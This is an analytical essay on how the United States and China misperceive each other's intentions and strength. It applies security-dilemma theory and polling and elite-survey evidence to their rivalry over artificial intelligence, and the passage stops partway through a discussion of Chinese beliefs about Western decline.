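# How the United States and China Misperceive Each Other, and How This Feeds a Security Dilemma in AI

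## The security dilemma and how beliefs about a rival feed it

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to be safer make another state less safe, so the other responds in kind and both end up less secure. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why countries that do not want a war may still arm against each other. Some now apply it to the United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Each government has to judge from incomplete evidence what the other intends to do with AI, and each relies largely on beliefs it already holds, such as that the rival is hostile or in decline. Mistaken beliefs can make a manageable rivalry dangerous, but a government that ignored accurate ones would leave itself vulnerable.

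John Herz, an American political scientist, named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when independent groups live side by side with no authority above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, each has reason to fear that others will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and because no group ever feels completely safe, they all keep gathering power. Herz wrote in the first years of the atomic bomb but thought the problem was as old as human society. The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at the same time. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), he saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats could overcome their mutual suspicion.

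The fullest early analysis came from another American political scientist, Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Jervis observed that people within a country can protect themselves without harming anyone, for example by putting bars on their windows, but states rarely can. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany built its navy against Britain, but thought the British overlooked how easily their own ships could seize German colonies and trade.

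### When the dilemma is severe

Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell the two apart.

Attack has the advantage when destroying a rival's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. A state then cannot wait for clear evidence of a threat, because a short war would end before its factories could produce more weapons. When defence has the advantage, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next build-up is smaller still, and the arms race dies down.

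Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can matter more than the balance itself. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century persuaded European governments that attackers had the advantage, and before 1914 they sought allies early, spent heavily on arms and planned to strike first. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory, although he allowed that war might have come anyway.

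How much a state reveals about its aims when it arms depends on distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell a defensive or civilian capability from an offensive or military one. A security seeker (Jervis's term is "status-quo power") arms only to protect what it has. A greedy state would use superior power to take what others have, even if it felt safe. If defensive arms look different from offensive ones, security seekers can recognise each other and greedy states reveal their aims.

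Jervis drew his main example from the nuclear arsenals of the 1970s. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the other side's missiles before they launch, so a rival learns little about a government's aims by watching it buy more. Submarine-launched missiles of that period were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they posed no threat to the other side's submarines. Each side could have built as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. Jervis conceded that officials who read the number of missiles as a sign of resolve would respond anyway.

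The two variables together give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell attack from defence** | Security seekers behave like greedy states, and arms races and first strikes are likely. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and security seekers can often find compatible policies. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
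| **Observers can tell attack from defence** | The dilemma disappears, but aggression can still succeed. Security seekers get some warning. | Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms, and greedy states reveal themselves. |

Governments also differ in how much danger they see in the same circumstances. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would still have a margin of safety even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

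### Why the same policy can be right or ruinous

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes two rival accounts of how conflicts grow. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), summarize them.

In the spiral model, mutual fear drives the conflict. One state threatens or punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The second state becomes angry or frightened, and widens its aims or becomes readier to fight for them. The first state concludes that its punishment was too mild and punishes harder, until two countries with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, a greedy state drives the conflict. Its opponent makes a concession, expecting goodwill in return, but the greedy state concludes that threats work and demands more. When the opponent finally stands firm, the greedy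 state does not believe the warning, pushes too far and sets off a war.

Suppose a government responds to a rival's new weapons by doubling its own. If the rival is arming out of fear, the build-up confirms that fear and the rival arms further. If the rival is greedy, the same build-up may persuade it that expansion would do it more harm than good. A concession would reassure a fearful rival but might encourage a greedy one to expand. The best policy therefore depends on the rival's intentions, which the government cannot observe directly.

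Disputes over policy towards a rival often come down to how each side judges the rival's intentions. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, concluded that spiral theorists and advocates of deterrence disagreed during the Cold War because they read Soviet intentions differently, not because they had different values or methods. He criticised the spiral theorists for assuming, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union was a security seeker. The 1930s show how dangerous that assumption can be. Many in Britain believed that skilful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, and British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a satisfied Germany, but with Hitler in power it helped to destroy Europe.

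According to the MIT notes, firmness also makes more sense when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, because it will then read any concession as weakness. An aggressor that believes itself innocent, as the notes portray Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, is more likely to see firmness as an unprovoked attack, so concessions may be safer. The notes also favour firmness when the rival's claims are illegitimate, when the rival is strong enough to think that its threats won the concession, and when what it wants would help it take more later. The last condition clearly bears on arguments over exports of advanced computer chips.

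A spiral can occur even when neither state misjudges the other. In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera (2018) separates cases in which a state misjudges its rival from those in which it knows its arms will frighten the other side but sees no other way to be safe. He calls the cases of misjudgment blunders and the others tragedies, and he uses the name "spiral model" only for the blunders. Charles Glaser similarly argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation. If the US-China rivalry over AI is a tragedy in Van Evera's sense, better information about each other's beliefs would help only slightly.

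Offensive realists argue that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions, so even peaceful states must assume the worst. Laboratory games in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) partly supported this view. Players could reassure each other, but less often than theory predicted, and low initial trust made reassurance harder.

### Images of a rival

Officials cannot observe another state's intentions, so they interpret new evidence through what political psychologists call an image, a settled belief about that state's aims, strength and character.

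The enemy image and the image of decline can lead a state to make similar moves for different reasons. The enemy image is the belief that the other state is hostile and about as strong as one's own. People who hold it usually also see the rival's leaders as a small, calculating group with a long-term plan, and they favor vigilance and arms. The image of decline, called the "degenerate" image in the academic literature, is the belief that the rival is weakening or failing and that its leaders have lost their will or their grip. An official who holds it may conclude that the rival will give way under pressure, or may fear that it will do something desperate while it still can.

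Two countries can also hold a mirror image of each other, in which each sees itself as peaceful and the other as aggressive. The phrase comes from Cold War research on Americans and Soviets, and a 1949 exchange shows the American side of it. When the Senate considered the treaty that created NATO, Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear it. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and recommended that any country that felt threatened remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Jervis explained that officials who know their own arms are defensive assume the other side knows it too, and so take its objections as proof of hostile intent. If officials on both sides reason this way, each side's complaints make the other more suspicious.

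Such images can change. By the mid-1970s, 36 percent of American military officers considered Soviet motives primarily defensive, whereas less than twenty years earlier officers had disagreed only over whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or merely expand. Two rivals can also hold mirror images of each other without being equally mistaken, since one may be roughly right about the other.

### The recurring errors

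The most general error is to interpret evidence to fit expectations. Jervis cited an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colour for their suit. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and at first sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Jervis argued that a prior belief has more effect when the evidence is more ambiguous and the person is more confident in the belief. Contrary evidence is especially easy to reconcile with a belief when it arrives piece by piece, because an official can explain away each piece on its own.

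He did not think this irrational. Nobody can interpret evidence without some theory, and a person who dropped a well-supported view at every anomaly would learn nothing. Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into his existing opinion of Hitler just as Neville Chamberlain did, and Churchill was right. Showing that an image of a rival is false therefore requires evidence about the rival, not just evidence that the person who holds the image interprets everything to fit it.

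Jervis also found that statesmen overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly out of caution. He pointed out that this caution may be sensible if a government thinks trusting an aggressor would be far worse than an unnecessary arms race.

Another common mistake is to see the rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively on their own initiative while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each concluded that the other was answering friendliness with hostility.

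People also fail to see that their own acts frighten others. Foreign Policy's 2022 column *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* cites a NATO video that dismissed Russian fears of the alliance as myths, and argues that Russians could sincerely hold those fears even if NATO had no aggressive plans. Van Evera gives the example of the Korean War, when American leaders in 1950 did not realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping US forces far from the Yalu river, its border with Korea. He argues that governments that miss such an interest mistake the resulting hostility for unprovoked malice and respond with more hostility.

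### From theory to AI

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian (2025) of Tsinghua University in Beijing applies the security dilemma to the United States and China. Xiao takes four elements of the dilemma from Herz (anarchy, mutual suspicion, competitive self-protection and a loss of security for everyone) and finds a counterpart for each.

Anarchy exists in AI because no binding international treaty governs it. On suspicion, she writes that China's industrial plan "Made in China 2025", its Belt and Road programme of overseas investment and its spending on high technology made Washington fear for its global leadership. The United States then tightened export controls, put Chinese firms on its Entity List, a register of foreign companies that face trade restrictions, and wrote of winning the race in its AI Action Plan. She writes that China sees these measures as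 an effort to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. On self-protection, she observes that many governments are adopting protectionist and security-minded policies, and she argues that American technology restrictions and exclusive alliances have made nobody safer.

Her account of suspicion is the most convincing part, because it shows each government citing the other's moves to justify its own. Her claim about lost security is weaker, because the surveys she cites found general anxiety, which the wars she lists in Ukraine and the Middle East could explain. She also assumes, without arguing for it, that both countries are seeking security. Yet she says China sees America as a power defending its dominance, which is much closer to a greedy state than a frightened one. A Chinese official who held that view would see little point in reassurance, as would an American official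 who saw China the same way.

Together, these ideas show how beliefs could turn a rivalry over AI into a crisis. An American official might already be convinced that China's leaders want to dominate Asia when a Chinese laboratory announces a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The announcement could reflect commercial ambition, defence or plans for attack, and the official's belief determines which seems likely. Washington prepares, perhaps with a new military programme or tighter controls on chips. Beijing interprets those preparations through its own beliefs about the United States and responds, and Washington takes the response as further evidence for its original belief. If a crisis then breaks out, over Taiwan for example, officials on both sides will have to interpret alerts and malfunctions within hours, relying on whatever beliefs they hold by then.

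## How hostile each country believes the other to be

Large majorities in both the United States and China dislike or distrust the other country, though Americans have become less likely to call China an enemy. Pollsters have often measured how hostile people in each country believe the other to be, but the polling in China is less reliable. Researchers know far less about what officials on either side think than about what the public thinks.

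### Public opinion in the two countries

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether China is a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. In its January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults, 28 percent chose "enemy", down from 42 percent in 2024, while 60 percent chose "competitor" and about one in ten chose "partner" (Silver and Clancy, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). Views differed widely by age and party, with 55 percent of Republicans aged 50 or over calling China an enemy, compared with 10 percent of Democrats under 50.

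The share of Americans who call China an enemy can change quickly. It fell from 35 to 25 percent between January and March 2022, and a year later it was 38 percent. Russia invaded Ukraine between the first two polls, which may have changed whom Americans thought of as an enemy. Dislike of China is steadier, with at least 71 percent of Americans telling Pew every spring since 2021 that they have an unfavourable opinion of the country. A serious crisis could therefore probably make the share who call China an enemy rise again quickly.

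Polls that word the question differently give similar results. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) describes two polls of about 1,000 adults each, from March and May 2026. In these polls, 37 percent of Americans called China a rival to compete with, 21 percent called it an adversary in conflict with the United States, 18 percent called it a necessary partner, and 21 percent did not know. More Americans saw China's economic power as the greater threat (56 percent) than its military power (29 percent), yet 69 percent supported banning the sale of sensitive high-tech products to China. Many Americans who see China mainly as an economic competitor therefore probably support the restrictions that people in China take as a sign of hostility.

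Between April and June 2025, the Chicago Council and the Carter Center polled 1,002 adults in mainland China by phone. In *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues reported that 83 percent said the United States was not a friend of China. This figure can't be compared directly with Pew's 28 percent, because the only other choice was "friend", and many of the 83 percent might have chosen "competitor" if they could. When asked what policy China should follow, 61 percent wanted a mixture of cooperation and limits on American power, and only 15 percent wanted mainly to limit American power.

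Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, asked people in China how far they agreed that the United States "poses a threat to China's national security". In July and August 2025, 61 percent of 1,428 respondents agreed, and between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026, 73 percent of 2,506 agreed. The earlier survey was a pilot, and both used a Chinese company's panel with quotas for age, sex and region instead of a random sample, so some of the rise may come from differences in who answered. Among those who saw a threat, 83 percent pointed to Taiwan and 80 percent to American economic influence, but only 31 percent to political values such as democracy and human rights.

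*Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reports the Chinese survey results most relevant to AI. The survey polled 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025. Asked which statements about American strategy they agreed with, 78.84 percent chose that the United States is trying to contain China's development and rise, and only 13 percent chose that it wants healthy competition. People who believe in containment can easily see American controls on AI chips as part of it. Respondents also rated "technological blockade and decoupling" a greater threat to China (3.28 out of 5) than advanced AI escaping human control (2.86).

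In a small experiment within the same survey, some respondents read positive, negative or neutral news reports about trade before answering questions about the United States, while others read nothing. Those who read nothing rated the United States 40.67 out of 100. Negative reports lowered the rating to 35.27, and positive ones raised it to 48.05. Neutral reports raised it slightly more, to 49.82, which suggests that the news people usually see about the United States is worse than neutral. That fits the studies in Johnston (2015), a collection edited with Mingming Shen of Peking University, which traced Chinese mistrust of the outside world to schooling and the media. The studies also found that people who thought their own country exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other.

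### Does China want to dominate the world?

Only one pair of questions allows a direct comparison between what Americans believe about Chinese aims and what people in China say they want. In 2026 the Chicago Council found that 78 percent of Americans thought China wanted to play a dominant role in the world, while 11 percent thought it wanted a shared role and 8 percent no leading role. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, by Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, reports that 41 percent of respondents in China in the 2025 phone survey thought their country should be the dominant world leader, 48 percent preferred shared leadership and 11 percent wanted no leadership role.

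The gap between 78 and 41 percent does not measure the size of any misperception. The 78 percent is the share of Americans who believe China wants dominance, not an estimate of how many Chinese people do. Most of those Americans were probably thinking of China's government. If so, whether they are right depends on what Xi Jinping and his colleagues want, not on Chinese public opinion. To measure a misperception of the Chinese public, a pollster would have to ask Americans what share of Chinese people want dominance and compare their guesses with the Chinese survey result.

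The Chinese figures are uncertain too. With a sample of this size and design, the seven-point lead for shared leadership could be due to chance. Respondents may also have guarded their answers. Beijing's official position is that China will never seek hegemony, so a cautious person on the phone with a stranger might choose "shared", which would make the 41 percent for "dominant" too low. But Xi told the Communist Party in 2017 that China was moving closer to centre stage, so a respondent eager to sound patriotic might choose "dominant". Smeltz and colleagues warn of self-censorship but point out that other organisations have found similar patterns. People may have guarded their answers in those surveys as well.

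"Shared leadership" can also mean different things. In 2012, most American elites who wanted their country to share leadership also thought it should be the most assertive of the leading nations. Beijing could reasonably doubt that Americans who say "shared" mean "equal," and Washington could have the same doubt about Chinese answers.

Americans agree with one another about China's aims much more than people in China do. Among Republicans, 89 percent said China wanted dominance, as did 76 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of independents. Only about one American in nine chose shared leadership, the most common answer in China. An American official who said China's aims were limited would contradict most voters in both parties.

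### What officials and experts believe

The beliefs of officials and their advisers matter more than those of the public, because officials decide whether to build weapons or restrict chips. The most direct comparison of elites dates from 2012, when the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and its partners in both countries surveyed 305 prominent Americans and 358 prominent Chinese from government, business, academia, the media and the military world. *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey* (Swaine, Odell and colleagues, 2013) reported that 27 percent of the Chinese government group called the United States an enemy, while 2 percent of the American government group called China one. Among the general public, the figures were 12 percent in China and 15 percent in the United States.

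The gap between the government groups is much weaker evidence than it looks. The American group had 54 members and the Chinese group 75, so the gap amounts to about twenty American respondents and one Chinese respondent. The Americans were serving national officials, while most of the Chinese were retired and had worked in provinces and cities. Chinese experts who discussed the results suggested that local officials see the United States mainly as a threat to political order in places such as Tibet because they deal with internal security. The survey also found that most respondents in each country believed that their own government took other countries' interests into account and that the other government did not.

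The more recent studies of elites cover one country at a time. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 American foreign policy professionals, most of them at think tanks, between August and October 2023. Only 6.3 percent of the 7,841 people they contacted completed the survey. Almost three quarters of the respondents leaned Democratic, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the Washington area. About 86 percent had an unfavourable opinion of China, but respondents disagreed about what to do. The table gives the weighted percentages for the 273 who answered anonymously.

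| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president should declare a new "Cold War" with China | 3 | 4 | 93 |
| The policy of engagement with China was a failure in the long run | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| China is a "whole-of-society threat" to the United States | 33 | 18 | 49 |
| Without rapid action to contain China, the United States and its allies will be in jeopardy | 34 | 23 | 43 |
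| The US military should defend Taiwan against a Chinese invasion | 57 | 19 | 24 |
| The US government should cooperate with China on shared concerns | 78 | 9 | 13 |

Cerny and Truex also tested whether people sound more hawkish when others can identify them, by asking a randomly chosen half of the respondents to enter their names. Across the whole sample this made little difference. But among the 108 people who said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China policy, those who gave their names were more hawkish on several questions, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they asked about pressure only at the end, so being asked for a name could have affected who reported it. However, their 55 interviews support the finding. Several people said they described their recommendations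 in terms of threats to make them more persuasive, and one called the result "hawkflation".

Chinese analysts who judge American intentions from think-tank reports and congressional hearings will therefore probably overestimate how hostile Washington's experts are. Cerny and Truex suspect that the experts also overestimate one another's hostility. American analysts may get a similarly skewed picture of China. At one Carnegie workshop, an American participant said that US defence analysts often learn about the PLA from unofficial writings by younger Chinese authors, who tend to stress China's growing capabilities.

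No comparable figures exist for Chinese elites, so researchers rely on publications and conversations. Yu Jie, a China specialist at the London think tank Chatham House, told The Diplomat (2024) that Beijing's strategists expected no significant improvement in relations before or after the 2024 American election. Her Chatham House report, *China 'under siege'* (2024), describes a leadership that feels encircled and is preparing for long-term enmity with the United States. *Chinese scholars highlight prolonged US-China competition*, published by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that more liberal scholars have lost influence in Chinese debates about America. If that is right, Chinese publications may also exaggerate how much experts agree, although nobody has tested this as Cerny and Truex did in Washington.

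### How the two governments describe each other

The language of American strategy documents has softened since 2017, when the first Trump administration's National Security Strategy treated China as one of the main powers trying to overturn the existing order. The National Security Strategy of November 2025 emphasised economic competition instead. The 2026 National Defense Strategy went further and called for "a decent peace, on terms favorable to Americans but that China can also accept". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race but mentions China only twice.

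American policy has softened less consistently. Washington lowered its tariffs under a November 2025 deal. It also agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips in China, but as of May 2026 Chinese restrictions had prevented any sales. An American official could see the offer as a concession that China rebuffed, while a Chinese official could see it as an attempt to keep China dependent on American chips.

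China's official language about AI is cooperative, and its 2025 global action plan called for countries to develop and regulate the technology together. But Chatham House attributes China's drive for scientific self-reliance and its "dual circulation" strategy, which aims to make the economy depend more on domestic demand, partly to a belief that Washington is pursuing containment. War on the Rocks described a Chinese report, published on the morning of a US-China summit, that credited China with resisting American containment and treated unification with Taiwan as inevitable, with only the date in question.

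These documents are weak evidence of intentions, because a greedy state has as much reason as a frightened one to call its aims peaceful. Their hostile passages are only slightly better evidence, because governments also write them to justify budgets or impress a domestic audience.

### The case that the hostility is real

These surveys and documents cannot show that either side is mistaken about the other. Some analysts think American fears of China are accurate. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue this in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They see the real misperception as American leaders' earlier assumption that a richer and more open Chinese economy would lead to a freer political system. They argue that the two governments want fundamentally different world orders, and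 that AI matters because it gives a country more power to shape that order. In their view, this political conflict causes weapons and technology races, so calming the race would not address the conflict.

Dodge and Hochberg's two main pieces of evidence are that China is building up its armed forces and planning to invade Taiwan, and that it has a record of enjoying the benefits of trade agreements while preventing other countries from enforcing its obligations. They expect China to treat an AI agreement the same way. American courts would hold American companies to the limits, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. Dodge and Hochberg therefore want the United States, in line with the deterrence model, to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny advanced technology to China and its allies as broadly as it can. They reply that Washington cannot decide on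 China's behalf whether there will be a "decent peace".

Taiwan is the strongest evidence for those who believe China is hostile, and people who disagree with them about policy accept much of it. They are less convincing when they explain China's interest in AI agreements as a plan to cheat and to slow the United States while China catches up. A frightened country that was behind would want limits too, so Chinese support for an agreement cannot show whether China is hostile or frightened. They would presumably also have counted Chinese opposition as a sign of bad intent. They may still be right about China, as Churchill was about Hitler, but their case has to rest on other evidence.

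Chinese officials can likewise argue that the United States does mean to contain China, and that the 78.84 percent in the CISS survey are right. A Chinese participant in the Carnegie workshops pointed to American deployments around China and to Washington's habit of siding against Beijing in China's disputes with its neighbours. The United States has since added tariffs and chip controls. Chinese officials could also cite Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation to deny technology to China as broadly as possible.

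The accuracy of this belief depends on what "contain" means. It is correct if "contain" means restricting China's access to the most advanced chips, which the United States does openly. The evidence that the United States wants to stop China's economic development altogether is mixed. One third of the professionals whom Cerny and Truex surveyed favoured rapid action to contain China, but a larger share disagreed. In a July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025), most Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China. *Popular support* (Zhang, 2025), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, gives the figure as 53 percent, up from 40 percent. The statement in the CISS survey did not separate limits on particular technologies from opposition to China's rise as a whole, so respondents could not say which they meant.

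### Replies to the case

In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Van Jackson, a security scholar who worked in the Pentagon under President Obama, accepts part of the hawks' case but thinks fear drives much of the danger. He doubts that either country has purely defensive aims. He thinks the PLA is taking seriously Xi's instruction to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and that the United States may also want to overturn the existing order. But he argues that officials who want only security still work in systems that reward suspicion, because nobody wants to look weak. He cites the nuclear analyst Tong Zhao, who warned that leaders, experts and the public in China could push one another until the country was fully mobilised for war, even if Xi had not decided to attack.

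Cerny and Truex found plenty of moderate views in Washington, although people express them less freely in public, so Jackson overstates when he says that virtually all opinion-makers in both countries are hawks. He is more convincing when he argues that a state can be greedy about one thing and frightened about another. He thinks neither country wants to launch a nuclear first strike, but Chinese strategists increasingly worry that American non-nuclear weapons could threaten China's nuclear forces. Beijing could want to take Taiwan by force and also sincerely fear an American attack on its nuclear arsenal. A new Chinese military AI system might then serve to take Taiwan, to protect the arsenal, or both.

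One country's belief that the other is hostile can also begin as a misperception and later become accurate. Susan Shirk, an American specialist on China whom Cerny and Truex quote, argues that China's aggression abroad and tight control at home are causing the containment it most fears. Yu attributes the rivalry to both American containment and China's economic downturn. If they are right, each side may now be correct that the other is hostile but mistaken about its own part in causing that hostility.

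### Telling a greedy state from a frightened one

Evidence can settle whether a state is greedy or frightened only where the two kinds of state would behave differently. Either kind would build up its armed forces and complain about its rival's, so this behavior doesn't distinguish them.

A frightened state should become less hostile when a threat recedes, while a greedy one might press harder. The 2025 phone survey in China was under way when the two governments announced a trade truce on 12 May. Before the announcement, 13 percent of respondents called the United States a friend, and afterwards 20 percent did. Support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18 to 28 percent. This looks more like fear than greed, but the two groups consisted of different people, and the truce concerned trade rather than arms. Warmer public opinion also doesn't prove that the leadership felt reassured.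 However, the studies that Johnston edited suggested that people in the Chinese government might respond well to credible American reassurance, even if they believed strongly in China's superiority.

A fearful state should become less afraid as it grows stronger, whereas a greedy state should demand more. Kafura and colleagues found that 25 percent of the Chinese respondents who thought China had the stronger economy wanted mainly to limit American power, compared with 15 percent of all respondents. Those who thought the American economy was stronger were more likely than average to want friendly cooperation. This pattern fits greed better than fear. Nationalism might also explain it, since a nationalist may both overrate China's strength and want to limit America's.

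In 2012 very few Chinese respondents wanted their country to be the single world leader, while 41 percent of those polled in 2025 wanted it to be the dominant one. Chinese ambition may have grown with the country's power, but the change is hard to interpret because "dominant" is a milder word than "single" and the 2012 poll covered only urban adults.

The United States and China disagree about what an invasion of Taiwan would show about China's aims. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would describe an invasion as recovering its own property, and many Chinese officials probably believe this. China's conduct afterwards would be better evidence, because a state that wanted only Taiwan would stop there, while one that wanted to dominate Asia would use the island to go further. Washington cannot get that evidence without first giving up Taiwan.

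A less demanding test would be to ask each government to give up something useful mainly for attack. China could limit the landing ships it would need to cross the Taiwan Strait, and the United States could limit the weapons that most threaten China's nuclear forces. Such limits would set back a greedy government's aims, but a frightened government could accept them if it trusted the other side to keep its side of the deal. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a frightened government would also refuse if it expected the other side to cheat.

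## The belief that the other country is in decline

A government has to judge how strong a rival is and whether that strength will last, as well as what the rival wants. In the early 2020s some American scholars came to believe that China was past its peak, while most Chinese officials and commentators believe the same of the United States. Believing that a rival is in decline can be as dangerous as seeing it as an enemy, because the belief changes how risky it seems to press the rival and how soon the rival seems likely to attack.

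A government is more likely to press a rival that it thinks is too weak to resist. Suppose Washington believes that China's economy is failing and cuts off China's access to another technology, expecting Beijing to make concessions. If China is stronger than Washington thinks, it retaliates instead, and the two governments end up in a confrontation that neither planned.

An official who fears that a declining rival will attack out of desperation thinks that preparations that could have taken ten years must now be finished in two. Seeing the rival as an enemy would not by itself create that deadline. The rival may have had no plan to attack, but it sees a sudden build-up and has to guess the reason.

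An official who believes the rival country is declining may conclude that it will give way under pressure, or that it will lash out. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, but both are reasons to do more against the rival now. The official could also decide to wait, expecting their own country's relative position to improve with time. Chinese leaders mostly chose to wait until recently.

### The American version: a China past its peak

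The best-known American version is the "peaking power" thesis, which the scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley set out in Foreign Policy's *China Is a Declining Power* (2021) and then in a book, *Danger Zone* (2022). They argue that a great power is most dangerous when its rise ends. Years of rapid growth have given it the means to challenge other countries, but when growth slows sharply, its leaders see that waiting will no longer get them what they want, so they repress dissent at home and expand abroad while they still can. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Beckley claimed that such countries have been the most dangerous kind over the past 150 years.

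In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley pointed out that China's economic growth had fallen by half in a decade and predicted that debt, foreign protectionism, resource depletion and an ageing population would reduce it much further. He and Brands cite historical cases including the United States, which built a powerful navy and expanded overseas in the 1890s after its long boom ended, and Russia, which sent about 170,000 soldiers to occupy Manchuria after its economy slumped around 1900. They also compare China with Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. According to *The Defining Decade*, a review of their book in The American Conservative, they see the same pattern in China's combative diplomacy, its behaviour in the Himalayas and the South China Sea, and its harsher repression at home. A writer in Small Wars Journal went further and described Xi Jinping as facing a "use it or lose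 it" choice.

According to the thesis, China is already declining, its leaders know this, and they will therefore lash out. Critics have disputed all three claims.

Some writers deny that China is in decline. Agee (2025), in *Peak China*, wrote that China has clearly risen, with the world's second-largest economy, a rapidly modernised military and investments across several continents. This is true, but it would also be true of a country at its peak, so it doesn't show whether the rise is over. The debate over China's direction also predates the thesis that China has peaked. Beckley and another scholar, Joshua Itzkowitz Shifrinson, debated China's rise in print in the winter of 2012–13, and a writer for the think tank Defense Priorities found Shifrinson's case that China was closing the gap more compelling. The gap can narrow even as China's growth slows, because an economy that grows at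 half its former pace may still grow faster than its rival's.

The second claim has little public evidence behind it. *Occidental Fall*, a study by Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias published in February 2026, found that Chinese leaders know about their domestic problems but have become more confident of overcoming them. Czin worked on China at the CIA and the White House before joining the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The study relied partly on Communist Party planning documents, in which the Party would be unlikely to admit despair. But the documents for the previous five-year plan lacked this confident tone, and it would be odd for the Party to adopt it if its leaders had become gloomier in private.

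The historical comparisons are the weakest part of the argument. A reviewer for Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed the attention to slowing growth but questioned the conclusion that the coming decade would be as dangerous as the years before 1914 and 1941. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia was growing too strong, and Japan in 1941 had lost its supply of American oil, so a slowing economy cannot by itself account for either war. The American case involved belligerence towards Spain, a much weaker country, so it is little evidence of whether a slowing power would attack a stronger one. Japan did not become aggressive during its long slowdown after 1990, although, unlike China, it could rely on an alliance with the United States.

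So far China has not lashed out in the way that Brands and Beckley feared. Czin and Matthias say it went "back to the gym" after the first trade war, making itself less dependent on the United States and building tools for economic retaliation. The thesis could still prove right, since it covers a whole decade. But Washington's interest in "Peak China" seems to have been highest in 2024. In *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet*, published that year in China Leadership Monitor, Ryan Hass argued against building policy on the idea, although he accepted that closer cooperation among American partners in Asia had limited China's prospects of getting its way there.

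Acting on the thesis could also help make it true. If the United States hurries to arm its allies and restrict China's technology because it expects an attack within a few years, Chinese leaders may conclude that their position really will worsen. People who think a rival is failing are also easily surprised by its successes, as many Americans were in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model comparable to leading American ones.

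### The Chinese version: "the East is rising, the West is declining"

In 2023 Xi told new members of the party's Central Committee that Western countries were increasingly in trouble, and spoke of "the rise of the East and decline of the West". Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, published the speech only in January 2025. Czin and Matthias consider it the most authoritative public evidence that the leadership believes the West is in decline.

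The timing suggests that the belief depends little on events. Xi had just abandoned his strict COVID policy, and China was dealing with the consequences. The American economy was growing strongly, Washington had recently restricted China's access to advanced chips, and the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier.

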